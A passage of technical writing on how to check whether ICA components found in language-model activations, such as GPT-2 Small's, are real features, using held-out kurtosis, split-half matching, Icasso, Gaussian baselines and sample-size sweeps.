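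The simplest test is to fit ICA on some documents and measure each component's kurtosis on others. A direction through a single noise activation loses its high kurtosis on new data, while a real feature keeps most of it. With 100,000 held-out tokens, the standard error of the kurtosis is about 0.015 for a Gaussian direction. For a feature that appears 100 times in those tokens, the error is roughly 10%, or more if the appearances come from only a few documents.

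The held-out sample must be large enough to rank candidate directions correctly. In one of Grozavescu and Girolami's simulations of a search for low kurtosis, a false direction scored better than the true one on a validation set of 800 points. A set of 12,800 points ranked them correctly, but this didn't help because the search had never proposed the true direction.

The split-half check suggested for word embeddings also works here. A researcher can fit ICA to each half of the documents, then match components across the two fits by how strongly their scores correlate on a third set of text. At 768 dimensions, the best of 768 unrelated components would correlate with a given component at only about 0.12, so a correlation of 0.8 is far above chance.

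The overlap between the two fits also gives an estimate of their accuracy. If each fit has an overlap α with the true direction and their errors are independent, the two fits overlap by about α², so an overlap of 0.8 between them suggests that α is about 0.9. The data has to be split by document, since otherwise both halves contain tokens from the same texts. Duplicate passages should also be removed, because a memorised string that occurs in both halves would produce a match.

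*Differences in Social Decision-Making between Proposers and Responders during the Ultimatum Game*, an EEG study with 128 electrodes, ran ICA three times from random starts and reported only the components that recurred.

Icasso, which Himberg and Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, makes this more systematic by running FastICA many times, from new starting points, on resampled data, or both. It then clusters the components by their correlations and scores each cluster by how much more similar its members are to each other than to components outside it. Resampling tests whether a component depends on the particular sample as well as on the search, but many resampled sets will still contain the token or document responsible for a false peak, so comparing components from separate halves of the data is a stricter test.

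The minimum of d²/n is only a lower bound on the kurtosis that the program finds in noise. We can measure the actual values by running it on Gaussian vectors with the same n and d. Whitening makes all Gaussian data of a given size and dimension equivalent, so one set of these runs can be used for every layer. If a component from the real data has no higher kurtosis than the components from the Gaussian runs, its kurtosis is not evidence that it is a real feature.

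Independent Gaussian vectors are an easy baseline to beat because they have no heavy tails and no correlation within documents. A harder test would use surrogate vectors with the same within-document correlation as the real activations.

The most direct way to learn how many tokens are enough is to fit the same layer on larger and larger samples and count how many components pass the other tests. If the count levels off, more text of the same kind won't help much, but if it is still rising at the largest sample, the fit needs more tokens.

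No one appears to have published such a sweep for a language model. Liu and Han varied the sample size but reported only convergence, not whether they found the same components each time. They have released fits to GPT-2 Small using 1 million and 5.5 million tokens, so it is possible to check how many components the two share. That would be only a partial test, because both samples come from the same documents and the later fit stopped after 20 iterations.

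A proper sweep would also test the estimates in this section. At 768 dimensions, components with a kurtosis near 50 should start to recur at roughly 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, and those near 10 at several hundred thousand. Running 230 iterations of ICA on 5.5 million tokens from one layer of GPT-2 Small takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 30 seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Repeating this for all 12 layers, with ten restarts at each sample size and sizes that triple up to 5.5 million tokens, would take only about an hour and a half.
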